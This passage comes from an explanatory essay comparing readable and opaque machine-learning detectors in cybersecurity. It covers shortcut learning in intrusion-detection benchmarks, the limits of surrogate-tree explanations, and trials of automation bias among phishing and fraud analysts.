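Breiman drew a different conclusion from the same effect. According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), he saw a conflict between simplicity and accuracy. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) reports that he suggested combining the good models into an ensemble, which may beat each of its members. The effect itself doesn't favor either approach. Rudin considers the freedom to choose among equally accurate models an advantage, since an expert can pick the most readable one. But those models can disagree about the accountant's login, so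 whether she is locked out may depend on which one the vendor happened to choose.

### Why noise favors simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, try to explain why large Rashomon sets are common. By noise they mean randomness in the outcome that makes it hard to predict. For example, whether a released prisoner commits another crime may depend on whether he finds a job. Their explanation has four steps:

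1. Noise increases the variance of a model's errors. Suppose a detector is wrong about 5% of logins, and then 20% of the labels flip at random. Its measured error becomes 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 23%. The variance for a single login is e(1 − e), where e is the error, so it rises from 0.05 to 0.18.
2. With more variance, results on the training data are a worse guide to results on new data.
3. Analysts notice this when they test on held-out data, and switch to a simpler family, such as shallower trees.
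4. Good models make up a larger share of the simpler family, so an even simpler one may be among them. Semenova and colleagues prove that the share grows for decision trees under certain assumptions, and observe it on 19 datasets.

The simple model may still perform poorly here, but the complex model can't do much better because there is little left to learn. Recent versions of Rudin's claim include this condition. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) focuses on tables with noisy outcomes, and *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* says that very sparse models match black boxes on "most tabular data problems with noise in the outcomes".

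A readable login detector should give up less accuracy than a readable malware detector. Login features often don't settle whether a login is legitimate. A login from a week-old laptop in a foreign hotel at two in the morning could come from the account's owner or a thief, and no model, however complex, can tell which from those features alone. A program's contents largely determine whether it is malicious, so a more complex model may keep finding useful patterns in them.

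### Bytes, packets and text

Rudin makes an exception for raw data such as pixels and sound, where the choice of algorithm affects performance. A program's bytes are similar. A rule such as "byte 40,112 is greater than 63" means nothing to a reader, and inserting one byte near the start of the file would shift everything after it. Before a readable model can use the bytes, someone has to turn them into meaningful features, such as the file's size or the system functions it calls.

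Converting raw files into prepared features need not reduce accuracy. *EMBER* (2018), which introduced an open dataset of Windows programs, compared boosted trees on prepared features with MalConv, a network that reads raw bytes. With a false-positive rate below 0.1%, the trees caught 92.99% of the malware and the network 92.2%. Below 1%, the figures were 98.2% and 97.3%. Good features can make a deep network unnecessary, as Rudin would expect. But the boosted trees are also opaque, because the ensemble contains 100 trees with up to 31 leaves each. *EMBER* also tested a single decision tree from a malware classifier made by Adobe, which flagged 53% of the harmless files and missed 8% of the malware. That tree was trained on other data, so its poor result is only weak evidence of how well a tree trained on EMBER could do.

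Connors and Sarkar (2022), in *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files*, trained a range of algorithms on the EMBER data. A random forest came within 1.67 points of the boosted trees' accuracy. A model labelled LG, presumably logistic regression, reached 87.37%, while a support vector machine reached 54.18%, barely better than chance. By the rule of thumb, such a wide spread gives little reason to expect an accurate simple model. But the near-chance result may also reflect poor tuning, and Rudin warns that researchers tend to neglect their baselines.

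Network packets are easier to put in a table because their headers already consist of named fields. They also have a long tradition of readable detection rules, which need not be less accurate. *Incorporating Gradients to Rules* (2024) describes CAPTAIN, a detector that tracks how programs, files and connections affect one another. Its rules stay readable, but it adjusts their parameters by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. It cut false alarms by more than 90% on average compared with traditional rules. It was also much more accurate than detectors that use a neural network to turn the same records into lists of numbers people can't interpret. This is the clearest counterexample in security to the trade-off between readability and accuracy, though the results were reported by the people who built the system.

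Other results on rules are harder to interpret. *Verification-Guided Specification Synthesis with Large Language Models for Intrusion Detection Rules* (2026) reports rules that detected 81.5% of attacks on household and industrial devices with a false-positive rate of 0.0%. The 81.5% measures how often the program wrote a working rule for a known attack, not how often its rules caught new ones. The 0.0% could be rounded from any rate below 0.05%, which would allow up to about 500 false alerts per million harmless events. The comparison included only other ways of generating rules, so it doesn't show what an opaque detector would have caught.

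A program can turn text into a table by counting words, but this discards their order and context. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) includes a spam dataset of this kind, with 57 numerical features such as the frequency of particular words. Boosted trees reached an F1 score of 0.957, logistic regression 0.921 and a single tree 0.915. The gap would probably be wider for phishing emails that imitate a manager's style without telltale words. Steerling-8B keeps the full text, with a moderate loss in performance.

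### What the general benchmarks compare

XNNTab is a neural network that uses a sparse autoencoder to separate its internal patterns. A second program describes each pattern with a short rule, and the prediction is a weighted sum of the patterns. Elhadri and colleagues compared XNNTab with opaque and simple models on seven datasets, using F1 scores averaged over the classes.

| Dataset | Boosted trees | XNNTab | Better of logistic regression and single tree |
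|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.815 | 0.795 | 0.787 |
| Bank customers leaving | 0.750 | 0.752 | 0.735 |
| Credit risk | 0.716 | 0.700 | 0.701 |
| Spam | 0.957 | 0.948 | 0.921 |
| Car ratings | 0.974 | 0.955 | 0.932 |
| Forest type | 0.942 | 0.878 | 0.844 |
| Phases of a gesture | 0.638 | 0.634 | 0.448 |

The simple models are within three points of boosted trees on the three datasets about people's finances, and 19 points behind on the gesture dataset. This roughly fits the noise argument, since people's finances depend on many things that aren't in the data. But seven datasets are too few to confirm it, and the last three, unlike the others, also have more than two classes.

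XNNTab closes most of the gap on gestures but is still 6.4 points behind on forest type, where it is also hardest to read. An average forest-type decision involves 115 active patterns, each described by a rule with about two conditions, compared with three patterns for a spam decision. The rules are also approximate. In a selection that Elhadri and colleagues list for the income data, each rule covers 24% to 82% of the training cases that strongly activate its pattern. They call the model fully interpretable but acknowledge that the rules are post hoc and sometimes incomplete.

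A much larger study, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, counting a method twice if it was used for both yes-or-no and numerical outcomes. On the 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, explainable boosting machines had a slight lead, naive Bayes (a simple probability model) did poorly, and the rest were hard to tell apart. But the study has no opaque baselines, so it can't show how much accuracy any of these methods gives up. Its conclusion that interpretable models can be "competitive" needs evidence from other studies.

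The study by Billa and colleagues is more useful on what counts as readable. They limited their trees to six levels because deeper ones typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. They counted nodes in trees and nonzero coefficients in linear models, but did not ask anyone to read the models. A program that searches for optimal sparse trees produced much smaller trees than the usual method, with only slightly worse predictions, but took about a hundred times as long to train. The developer has to wait for this training only once, and it does not delay the person trying to understand a lockout.

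Earlier studies also disagree partly because they measured different things. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. One, by Johansson and colleagues in 2011, compared ensembles with trees and rule lists on 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks, and treated a model as interpretable because of its type. On average, the best readable method trailed random forests by less than five percentage points in accuracy and less than 0.1 in AUC, a measure that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking. Garouani and colleagues call this a limited penalty, but a gap of 0.1 would be a fifth of that range.

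In 2022, Bell and colleagues tested whether people could anticipate the output of public policy models and identify their key features, and asked participants how well they felt they understood each model. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but the supposedly interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain. This supports Rudin less than it first appears to, because a trade-off can also disappear when people understand the simple model no better than the black box.

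### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

A security team can't learn what it needs to know from any of these average scores. *A Novel Hierarchical Intrusion Detection System* (2018) compared several algorithms on network traffic. A learned rule list was 94.5% accurate and a random forest 95.6%, so the readable rules seem to give up little accuracy.

| | Rule list | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
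| Accuracy | 94.5% | 95.6% |
| Recall | 93.4% | 93.1% |
| False-positive rate | 4.47% | 1.88% |
| False alerts among 999,900 harmless events | 44,696 | 18,798 |

The last row applies the rates to the earlier example with 100 attack events. Both models catch about 93 of them, but the rule list raises almost 26,000 more false alerts. At three minutes each, these would take about 1,300 hours to check. This difference is hard to see in the accuracy figures because they average each model's success rates on attacks and on harmless traffic, as if half of all traffic were attacks.

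F1 has a similar problem because it depends on precision, which falls when attacks are rare. AUC doesn't depend on how common attacks are, but it averages over every possible false-positive rate, including rates no SOC could tolerate. For example, two very different detectors can both have an AUC of 0.999. The first catches nothing until its false-positive rate reaches 0.1%, and then catches everything. The second catches 99.9% of attacks with no false alarms, but finds the rest only by flagging every event. A team that can tolerate a false-positive rate of at most 0.05% would catch no attacks with the first detector and nearly all of them with the second.

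Real detectors are less extreme, but a high AUC can still be misleading. *EMBER2024* (2025), a newer version of the EMBER malware dataset, reports an AUC of 0.9949 for boosted trees. At a false-positive rate of 1%, which is already too high for most teams, the trees missed 5.5% of the malware.

It is fairer to set each model's threshold to produce the number of false alerts the team can handle, and then compare recall. This comparison may penalize small trees more than average accuracy does, because a tree has only as many different scores as it has leaves. If 0.4% of harmless logins reach the leaf with a score of 0.90 in the four-leaf login tree, the team can choose a false-positive rate of 0.4% or more, or no alerts at all. It can't choose 0.1% without adding questions to the tree. An explainable boosting machine adds up many small contributions, so its threshold can move in much finer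 steps.

The test also needs many harmless examples. In the PDF malware test from Shreekumar and colleagues, the best network raised no false alarms on about 1,000 harmless files. By a standard statistical rule, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms per million harmless files.

Comparisons of readable and opaque security detectors at the same low false-positive rate are hard to find and may not exist. Connors and Sarkar come closest, since they calculated AUC only for false-positive rates below 1%. But that AUC still averages over a range, and a logistic regression on all of EMBER's features may be too long for anyone to read. A team could fill this gap fairly easily by training a sparse tree, an explainable boosting machine and boosted trees on the EMBER features, setting each to flag 0.1% of harmless files, and reporting each model's recall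 and size.

Vendors could do the same with their own data. Rudin suggests requiring organizations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. For a security product, the useful figure would be recall at the false-positive rate the customer will use in production.

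## What can a near-perfect test score hide?

A detector can achieve high recall at a realistic false-positive rate on a test by learning a pattern in the data that has nothing to do with attacks. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut. The word "Posting" in the newsgroup headers was one, because it separated atheists from Christians only in that collection of posts. If every thief in a company's records happened to use a new laptop, a detector could get a perfect score by flagging new laptops, but it would still lock out the accountant for using one.

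Developers usually split one set of recordings at random, train the model on most of it and test on the rest. Any quirk in how the data was recorded is then present in both parts, so the test can't reveal whether the model relies on it.

### Why security datasets contain so many shortcuts

Real network traffic is private and hard to label afterward as attack or harmless, so most researchers rely on public datasets staged in a laboratory, with scripted attacks on a few machines. Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024), in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, examined the raw traffic of seven widely used datasets. In CIC-IDS-2017, which has 14 machines, every denial-of-service attack (a flood of requests meant to overwhelm a server) hit the same default web page. In 97% of these connections the server sent back about 11,595 bytes, which never happened in the harmless traffic. A detector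 can therefore score almost perfectly by recognizing the size of one page. Flood and colleagues matched the 99.7% accuracy of a published deep network with a random forest that used three features instead of 100.

Some of the staged attacks never worked, because the scripts aimed them at closed ports or secure services. None of the 38 research papers that Flood and colleagues reviewed mentioned this. The team also found a connection setting that identified one attack tool almost perfectly in the 2018 version of the dataset. In the 2017 version, the same setting identified none of that tool's connections, so its success in 2018 can't have had much to do with how the tool works.

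The destination port, a number that identifies which service a connection is for, is another common shortcut. D’hooge, Verkerken and colleagues used it as the only feature on ten datasets and separated attacks from harmless traffic with 70% to 100% accuracy.

### How Trustee extracts a tree

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, built a tool called Trustee to look for such faults in published detectors. It fits a global surrogate, in this case a small decision tree, as follows:

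1. Run the opaque model on its training data and record its verdicts. The tree will learn these verdicts, right or wrong, instead of the true labels.
2. Draw a random sample of about 30% of the data and grow a tree on part of it.
3. Run the tree on the rest of the sample. Wherever it disagrees with the model, add the case to the data again with the model's verdict, so that later trees see more of the difficult cases.
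4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 50 times, and keep the tree that agrees best with the model.
5. Cut this tree down to the branches that handle the most cases, typically ten.
6. Repeat all of this about ten times, and choose the tree that agrees most with the others.

The pruning in step 5 makes a big difference to readability. Before pruning, one extracted tree had 899 nodes, which made it no easier to read than the model it imitated.

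Jacobs and colleagues call the agreement between the tree and the model "fidelity". For detectors that sort traffic into classes, they measure it as an F1 score, treating the model's verdicts as the correct answers. Fidelity is weaker than faithfulness, because a tree can reach the same verdicts as the model for different reasons.

### A perfect imitation that was wrong about the model

The difference matters in their first case, a deep network that distinguished ordinary traffic from traffic sent through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel. The network used the first 784 bytes of each session, and its developers had reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. Trustee imitated the network with a decision tree of three checks, each on a single byte, and the tree classified every test case as the network did.

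None of the three bytes has anything to do with VPNs. The ordinary recordings all began with Ethernet headers, which contain the machines' hardware addresses, but about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked these headers, which shifted the rest of their bytes to different positions. Byte 49 was therefore part of a hardware address in the ordinary samples, while in most VPN samples it was the code for the transport protocol, either 6 or 17. The tree's first split tests whether byte 49 is at most 17. This test alone almost separates the two kinds of traffic, because only two of the machines that produced the ordinary traffic had such a low number there.

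Jacobs and colleagues then changed these three bytes in the VPN samples to look like ordinary traffic. If the network worked like the tree, it would misclassify every VPN sample. They also altered longer stretches of bytes.

| Bytes altered | Average recall | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.861 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.757 | 0.734 |
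| 0 to 127 | 0.555 | 0.398 |

Changing the three bytes made no difference, so the tree was wrong about what the network needed even though it had reproduced every output. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that nobody should expect three questions to capture the whole network, and they take the result mainly as a sign that the network had found other shortcuts. That is probably right, since its accuracy fell to roughly the level of a coin flip when they altered the first 128 bytes. But the result is also a serious problem for surrogate trees. A year later, in *A NetAI Manifesto (Part I)*, Willinger, Gupta and colleagues, who include most of Trustee's developers, still recommended the trees for examining "how or why the trained black-box model makes its decisions", which the VPN tree couldn't do.

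The likely reason is that a missing header changes dozens of bytes. Because these bytes vary together in the data, a tree needs only a few of them, and the program picks the ones that split the samples best. The network may rely on many of them together. Comparing verdicts on the same data can't show whether it does, but changing some bytes and leaving the others alone can.

The unchanged score is also better evidence than the scores that fell, which are open to the usual objection that a score may drop only because the altered samples are strange.

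The same mistake could easily happen with logins. Suppose new laptops and unusual countries nearly always occur together in the company's records. A surrogate tree might check only for a new laptop and still match every past verdict. The analyst then says the new laptop caused the lockout, so the accountant switches back to her old one. She is locked out again because the detector was reacting to the country.

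### Perfect Heartbleed scores and 1,000 missed attacks

Heartbleed was a flaw in widely used encryption software. An attacker sends a short message but declares it to be long, and a vulnerable server fills its reply with whatever is in its memory, up to the declared length. Jacobs and colleagues trained a random forest on CIC-IDS-2017 to recognize 13 kinds of attack, as several published studies had done. It had perfect precision and recall on Heartbleed, but the test data contained only three Heartbleed examples, compared with as many as 680,000 of a common flooding attack.

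The first test in the extracted tree was whether the largest packet from the server exceeded about 12,000 bytes. An expert would probably approve of this, because Heartbleed leaks data through oversized replies. But in the examples, the attacker had also never closed the connection between messages, so the total time between the server's packets was unusually long. When Jacobs and colleagues used the same tool to generate 1,000 attacks with the same packet sizes, but closed each connection once the server had leaked its data, the forest detected none of them.

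The tree was misleading here too. The new attacks had the same packet sizes, so a detector that worked like the tree should have caught them. The forest must also have needed another signal, most likely the long connection times. An expert who trusted the forest because its tree made sense would have trusted a detector that attackers could evade by closing their connections early.

### The time-to-live shortcut

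Another detector, nPrintML, used the individual bits of a connection's first five packets as features, 4,480 in all, and had an F1 score of 0.999 on CIC-IDS-2017. The top questions in its extracted tree tested bits of the "time to live" counter, which the sending machine sets and each router on the way lowers by one. In this dataset, the attackers' Linux machine started the counter at 64 and their Windows machine started it at 128. All the attacks came from outside the network, and the harmless traffic came from inside it. The counter therefore indicated which machine had sent a packet and from how far away, but not what the packet did.

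Removing the shortcut didn't help. Jacobs and colleagues kept deleting prominent features, including the time-to-live bits, and retraining the model. The F1 score was still 0.990 when only one group of optional header fields was left.

They then ran the original model on traffic from their own campus, with about 1,340 connections each of denial-of-service attempts, port scans and apparently harmless traffic. Its average F1 score was 0.282, below the roughly 0.33 expected from random guessing among three equally common classes. The model detected none of the denial-of-service attempts and 14% of the port scans. It had learned to recognize a scan by the absence of a second packet, but most scanners on the campus network sent one. The campus labels came from a conventional rule-based detector and may include mistakes, though hardly enough to explain the fall from 0.999.

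This history casts doubt on the 2026 case study of XSEC, the prototype network for which time to live was also among the most important features. Shreekumar and colleagues drew their network intrusion data from an extension of an older dataset, UNSW-NB15. According to *A Survey of Network-based Intrusion Detection Data Sets* (2019), the UNSW-NB15 traffic was generated with a commercial tool in a small emulated environment over 31 hours, using 45 IP addresses. Flood and colleagues separated its attacks from its harmless traffic with 98% accuracy using only the protocol and time-to-live features. They think time to live reveals a machine's operating system, and the attacked machines ran a different mix of systems from those that received harmless traffic.

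XSEC's feature is therefore very probably another shortcut. The typical harmless value of 31 and the malicious example's 254 are one below 32 and 255, as you would expect if two groups of machines had different starting values for the counter. Shreekumar and colleagues say that the pattern is specific to this dataset and that the counter reflects network paths and machine settings. But they present it as a success that XSEC ranks the feature in its top three, while LIME and SHAP, applied to a different network, rank it between 8th and 31st. That comparison can't show which explanations are better, because the other network may have relied on the counter less, which would probably make it the better detector.

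The explanations may be perfectly faithful to the model. They also pointed to the counter in both errors that Shreekumar and colleagues analyze, where XSEC let through an attack with the value 31 and flagged a harmless connection with the value 254. An attacker could exploit this, because a sender can choose the starting value. When Flood and colleagues changed the protocol and time-to-live features of the attacks in UNSW-NB15 to match harmless traffic, they fooled every model they tried. To find out how much of XSEC's 99.15% accuracy depends on the counter, someone would have to retrain it without that feature and test it on another network.

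### Detectors that a tree can't imitate

Trustee's fourth case was Kitsune, an ensemble of neural networks that learns what normal traffic looks like and gives unusual traffic a high anomaly score. Its test data included Mirai, malware that takes over household devices. The tree Trustee extracted from Kitsune relied on the number of packets per time window, which made sense because the staged attack sent about six times as many packets per second as the normal traffic. When Jacobs and colleagues spaced the attack packets out, Kitsune's scores for the attack fell into the normal range.

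To study how well intrusion detectors for internet-connected devices can be explained, Kumar and Thing (2024) applied Trustee to Kitsune and three newer detectors. These detectors output scores, so fidelity here is 1 for a tree that imitates the detector perfectly and 0 for one that does no better than always predicting the average score. On the Mirai data, the pruned tree for Kitsune reached 0.72, while those for the other three were at zero or slightly below. For a detector called HELAD, even an unpruned tree with 26,289 nodes had a fidelity of zero.

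SHAP's top features conflicted with the tree's for two of the three detectors on which Kumar and Thing could run it. The two methods agreed only for HorusEye, whose tree had negative fidelity, so that agreement means little. HELAD, which no tree could imitate, was also the detector least affected when Kumar and Thing slowed down the attack, so in this small comparison a detector could be robust without being easy to explain.

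### Are newer datasets any better?

The newer datasets that researchers have audited have much the same problems. Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, examined a benchmark of 3.6 million connections from household and industrial devices. Excluding one attack type that intercepts other machines' traffic, 99.5% of the attack connections came from a single machine. The dataset's creators had also recorded each type of attack in its own time window, so a detector could identify attacks by when they were recorded.

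Roy and Minu kept each recording session entirely in either the training or the test data, and compared models with and without timestamps. The figures are F1 scores averaged over attacks and harmless traffic.

| Model | Traffic behavior only | With timestamps |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 92.58% | 99.28% |
| Random forest | 92.59% | 97.37% |
| Deep network | 92.55% | 84.07% |
| Linear model | 90.62% | 90.62% |

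Tree ensembles can pick out separate time windows, but a linear model can't because it gives time a single weight. The linear model is almost nine points behind the boosted trees with timestamps and two points behind without them, so some of the accuracy that opaque models gain on benchmarks may come from exploiting shortcuts more effectively. The two-point gap understates the difference between the models, though, since the linear model caught only 29% of password-guessing attacks and the boosted trees caught 93%. Scores on behavior alone also varied by seven or eight points between runs, so small differences in those scores mean little.

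Good average scores in the audit also hid failures to detect DNS beaconing, in which infected machines quietly contact their controller. All four models missed every case when given only traffic behavior.

*Frequency-Domain Mixing Data Augmentation for Malicious Traffic Detection* (2026) also found shortcuts in CIC-IDS2017 and in a newer dataset of encrypted web-address lookups. *ProtoTab* (2026) cites reassessments of encrypted-traffic classifiers in which accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points after controlling for identifying fields and overlap between training and test data. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) warns that IP addresses can seem informative on a static network but become unreliable once addresses change.

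Making a suspicious feature less precise doesn't necessarily help either. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) grouped port numbers into broad ranges so that models couldn't memorize individual ports. The models still failed on two other industrial datasets. A decision tree relied mainly on one range. That range was 96 times as common in the original attack traffic as in one new dataset, and 435 times as common as in the other. So readable models learn shortcuts too, although a person is more likely to notice them.

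### Exposing a bad detector and certifying a good one

Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that their tool can't show that a model is trustworthy, even when it finds no shortcuts. One confirmed shortcut is enough to show that a model can't be trusted, but certifying a detector would require ruling out every shortcut, including those that nobody has thought of. The nPrintML experiments show how hard this is, since removing one shortcut after another left the score almost unchanged.

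A suspicious explanation still needs confirmation. Jacobs and colleagues note that a tree with very few questions may simply mean that the task is easy. The VPN tree shows that even when the suspicion is correct, the features named in the tree may not be the ones that matter. In these cases the researchers used the explanation to decide where to look, and the evidence against the model came from tests with altered bytes, new attacks and campus traffic.

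Explanations have a good record in this limited role. Willinger and colleagues used Trustee on more than half a dozen frequently cited models and report that it was especially good at refuting claims that a model works. They chose models whose code and data were public, so the results don't show how common such faults are. They had also hoped that the extracted trees might teach experts valid new ways to recognize attacks, but as of 2023 they knew of no case in networking where this had happened.

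Better evidence that a detector works must come from data that don't share the incidental patterns of its training set. Flood and colleagues recommend testing on attack types or datasets the detector hasn't seen. They also varied how an attack was staged, replacing the single denial-of-service scenario in CIC-IDS-2017 with 60 combinations of page size and connection speed, so that a detector could no longer succeed by memorizing the size of one page.

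## Do explanations help security analysts decide better?

Even a detector that passes such tests will sometimes be wrong, and many organizations rely on an analyst to catch its mistakes. An explanation of why the detector flagged the accountant should help the analyst tell whether she or a thief logged in. Researchers have rarely tested whether such explanations help security analysts, and the results so far are mostly discouraging.

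### What analysts ask for

Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners in 2021 and 2022 for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*. The practitioners worried most about false positives. One manager said customers who find a tool's false-positive rate annoying will "immediately throw it out". Practitioners were less likely to drop a tool for missing attacks, because they expected every tool to miss some and often ran several together.

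Most of them did find machine-learning tools hard to use, partly because the output was hard to reason about. But they didn't always find rules easier. The same manager described analysts who get an alert from someone else's rule and have to track down the rule's author to learn what the alert means.

The interviewers described four kinds of explanation: highlighted features, a confidence score, similar past cases and the history of the suspicious object. Between 14 and 16 of the 18 practitioners thought each would help. Ten wanted explanations so they could check whether the model was right, and nine wanted to understand the event itself. Feature attribution mainly helps with checking the model. To understand an event, practitioners wanted to know who was attacking, whether the attack had happened before and what to block. For the accountant's login, a travel booking would be more informative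 than "country 0.45, device 0.35". Some also feared that a wrong explanation could lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack.

That fear has since grown. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 SOC practitioners about language models. Almost all of them gave over-reliance the highest risk rating, mainly because they worried that analysts would trust a wrong all-clear and miss an attack. Many wanted the model to give reasons and sources so they could check its output, but one engineer pointed out that a model's reasoning can sound right when its answer is wrong.

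One security chief in the study had already deployed a language model to triage "impossible traveler" alerts, which fire when an account logs in from two distant places within too short a time. The accountant could easily set one off. An analyst who favored automatic responses said an accidental lockout is "not a big deal" because an administrator can undo it the next day, but the accountant might disagree.

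### Microsoft's phishing trial

Interviews can show what analysts want, but not whether it improves their decisions. The most direct evidence on that comes from a Microsoft experiment, which Bono (2025) describes in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. Employees report emails that they suspect of phishing, meaning messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money. Microsoft's agent judges each email "malicious" or "not malicious" and writes a short reason. Bono randomly assigned 167 professional analysts from outside the company to three groups:

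- The Control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, without any AI.
- The Aware group (56) saw the emails that the agent judged malicious first. They also saw its verdicts and could read its reasons.
- The Blind group (59) saw the emails in the same kind of order as the Aware group, but didn't know that an agent was involved.

Each analyst judged a queue of 25 emails, drawn from 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono planted errors by reversing some verdicts and replacing the agent's reasons with ones that fitted the new verdicts. For example, a phishing email that impersonated Microsoft 365 was given the reason the agent had written for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Each queue contained one attack labelled "not malicious" and one harmless email labelled "malicious". Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of the agent's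 "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right, which was true of each queue.

In the headline result, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute. This figure assumes that analysts never see the emails the agent classifies as harmless, which is how the product works. In the trial they saw all 25 emails, so Bono calculated the gain from their speed and accuracy on the emails the product would have shown them. Bono applied the same calculation to the Blind group and attributed 83% of the gain to the agent's sorting of the queue and 17% to analysts knowing its verdicts and reasons.

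The 83% therefore comes from removing harmless emails, since reordering emails saves no time for an analyst who still reads them all. Much of the gain is arithmetic, because if 11.8% of emails are malicious, a queue of only malicious emails has 8.5 times as many attacks per email. The actual gain was smaller because Aware analysts spent longer on malicious emails. The gain fell to 3.1 times when more of the emails were malicious and the agent was less accurate. Verdicts and reasons contributed between 13% and 22% in all four of Bono's scenarios.

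The effect on the analysts' own judgment matters more for the question of human review.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts wrong without the agent | Analysts wrong with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Malicious | 18% | 12% |
| Harmless | Not malicious | 35% | 14% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 48% | 54% |
| Attack | Not malicious (planted error) | 17% | 46% |

The differences in the second and fourth rows are statistically significant. The agent's correct all-clears prevented many false alarms, but its wrong ones made analysts miss nearly half of the attacks it had cleared. Its wrong "malicious" verdicts had no significant effect, but an effect could have gone undetected because each analyst saw only one such error and the groups were small. The true difference could plausibly be as large as 25 percentage points.

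### Why wrong all-clears did more damage

People tend to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm, from errors of commission, where someone acts on bad advice. Microsoft's agent caused errors of omission, but it is not clear that it caused errors of commission.

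One possible reason is that Bono had told the analysts to expect fewer errors among the "not malicious" verdicts. Their pay also depended on speed and on a score that gave four points for recognizing an attack and one for recognizing a harmless email. If a "not malicious" verdict is right 95% of the time, agreeing with it without looking earns 0.95 points on average, while disagreeing earns 0.05 × 4, or 0.2, so some deference was sensible. But agreeing with a "malicious" verdict earns even more, 3.2 points on average against 0.2 for disagreeing, so the incentives can't explain why only the "not malicious" verdicts had a clear effect.

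The Control group's results suggest a better explanation. Analysts without the agent were already very suspicious, wrongly flagging 35% of the ordinary harmless emails and 48% of the harmless ones that Bono used for planted errors. For analysts this suspicious, a "malicious" verdict often matched what they already thought, while a "not malicious" verdict gave them a reason to relax.

The content of the reasons may have mattered too. In Bono's examples, the reason given for a "malicious" verdict is a fake DocuSign notice and a link to a suspicious domain, which an analyst can check. The reason for a "not malicious" verdict is mostly that the agent found nothing wrong, which an analyst can check only by repeating the investigation. The trial didn't test this idea. It also can't rule out an effect of order, because the Aware group always saw the planted "not malicious" verdict after the first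 five emails, while the Control group saw it at a random point. Bono's comparison of errors leaves out the Blind group, which could have helped to settle this.

The agent still helped overall under the trial's scoring, if we count only the two significant differences. In each queue, Aware analysts cleared about four more of the 19 ordinary harmless emails, worth 4 points, but lost 1.2 points on average by missing the planted attack more often. Bono's conclusion that analysts shouldn't review all-clears because they mostly agree with them seems too quick. In the trial, 54% of the Aware analysts caught the attack that the agent had cleared, and nobody would catch it if the system closed the email automatically. An organization may still decide that the time saved is worth the extra missed attacks.

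Microsoft sells the agent and ran the trial, so an independent repetition would be valuable. The trial also can't separate the effect of the verdict from that of the reason, because the Aware group got both. The verdict appeared on the main screen and the reason in a separate text file, which some analysts may never have opened. A "not malicious" verdict without a reason might have misled them just as often.

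### Does expertise protect against automation bias?

Many experiments on automation bias use volunteers who know little about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all tested experts on tasks from their own field, and the other studies that tested experts this way found weaker evidence of bias. Similarly, Kahn and colleagues found that 236 cadets at the US military academy West Point were better than members of the public at judging when to trust an algorithm's advice on a target-identification task. The cadets' training may be the reason, but the comparison can't establish that.

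Expertise evidently doesn't fully protect people from these errors, since Microsoft's participants were professionals doing a familiar task for performance pay. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review in which people made more of these errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A better detector could therefore leave reviewers less prepared for its remaining mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size of the bias also appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

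### Fraud analysts and meaningless explanations

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes an older experiment that did separate the explanation from the verdict. It involved three professional fraud analysts at an online retailer. The retailer's random forest automatically approves low-risk purchases and rejects high-risk ones. Analysts review the rest and can approve a purchase, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague.

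The analysts judged 500 purchases under each of seven conditions. They saw the transaction data alone, the data with the model's score, or the data and score with one of five explanations. Three explanations came from real methods: LIME, Tree SHAP and TreeInterpreter, a similar method for trees. The other two were placebos, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the purchase time.

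Amarasinghe and colleagues measured the revenue lost to wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. They counted approving a fraudulent purchase as a loss of three times its value, and declining an honest one as a loss of 0.8 times its value. They also added a time penalty for each purchase an analyst passed on.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Share of fraud caught |
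|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 9.5% | 79 | 49% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 | 49% |
| With Tree SHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 38% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 41% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 39% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56 | 39% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 | 30% |

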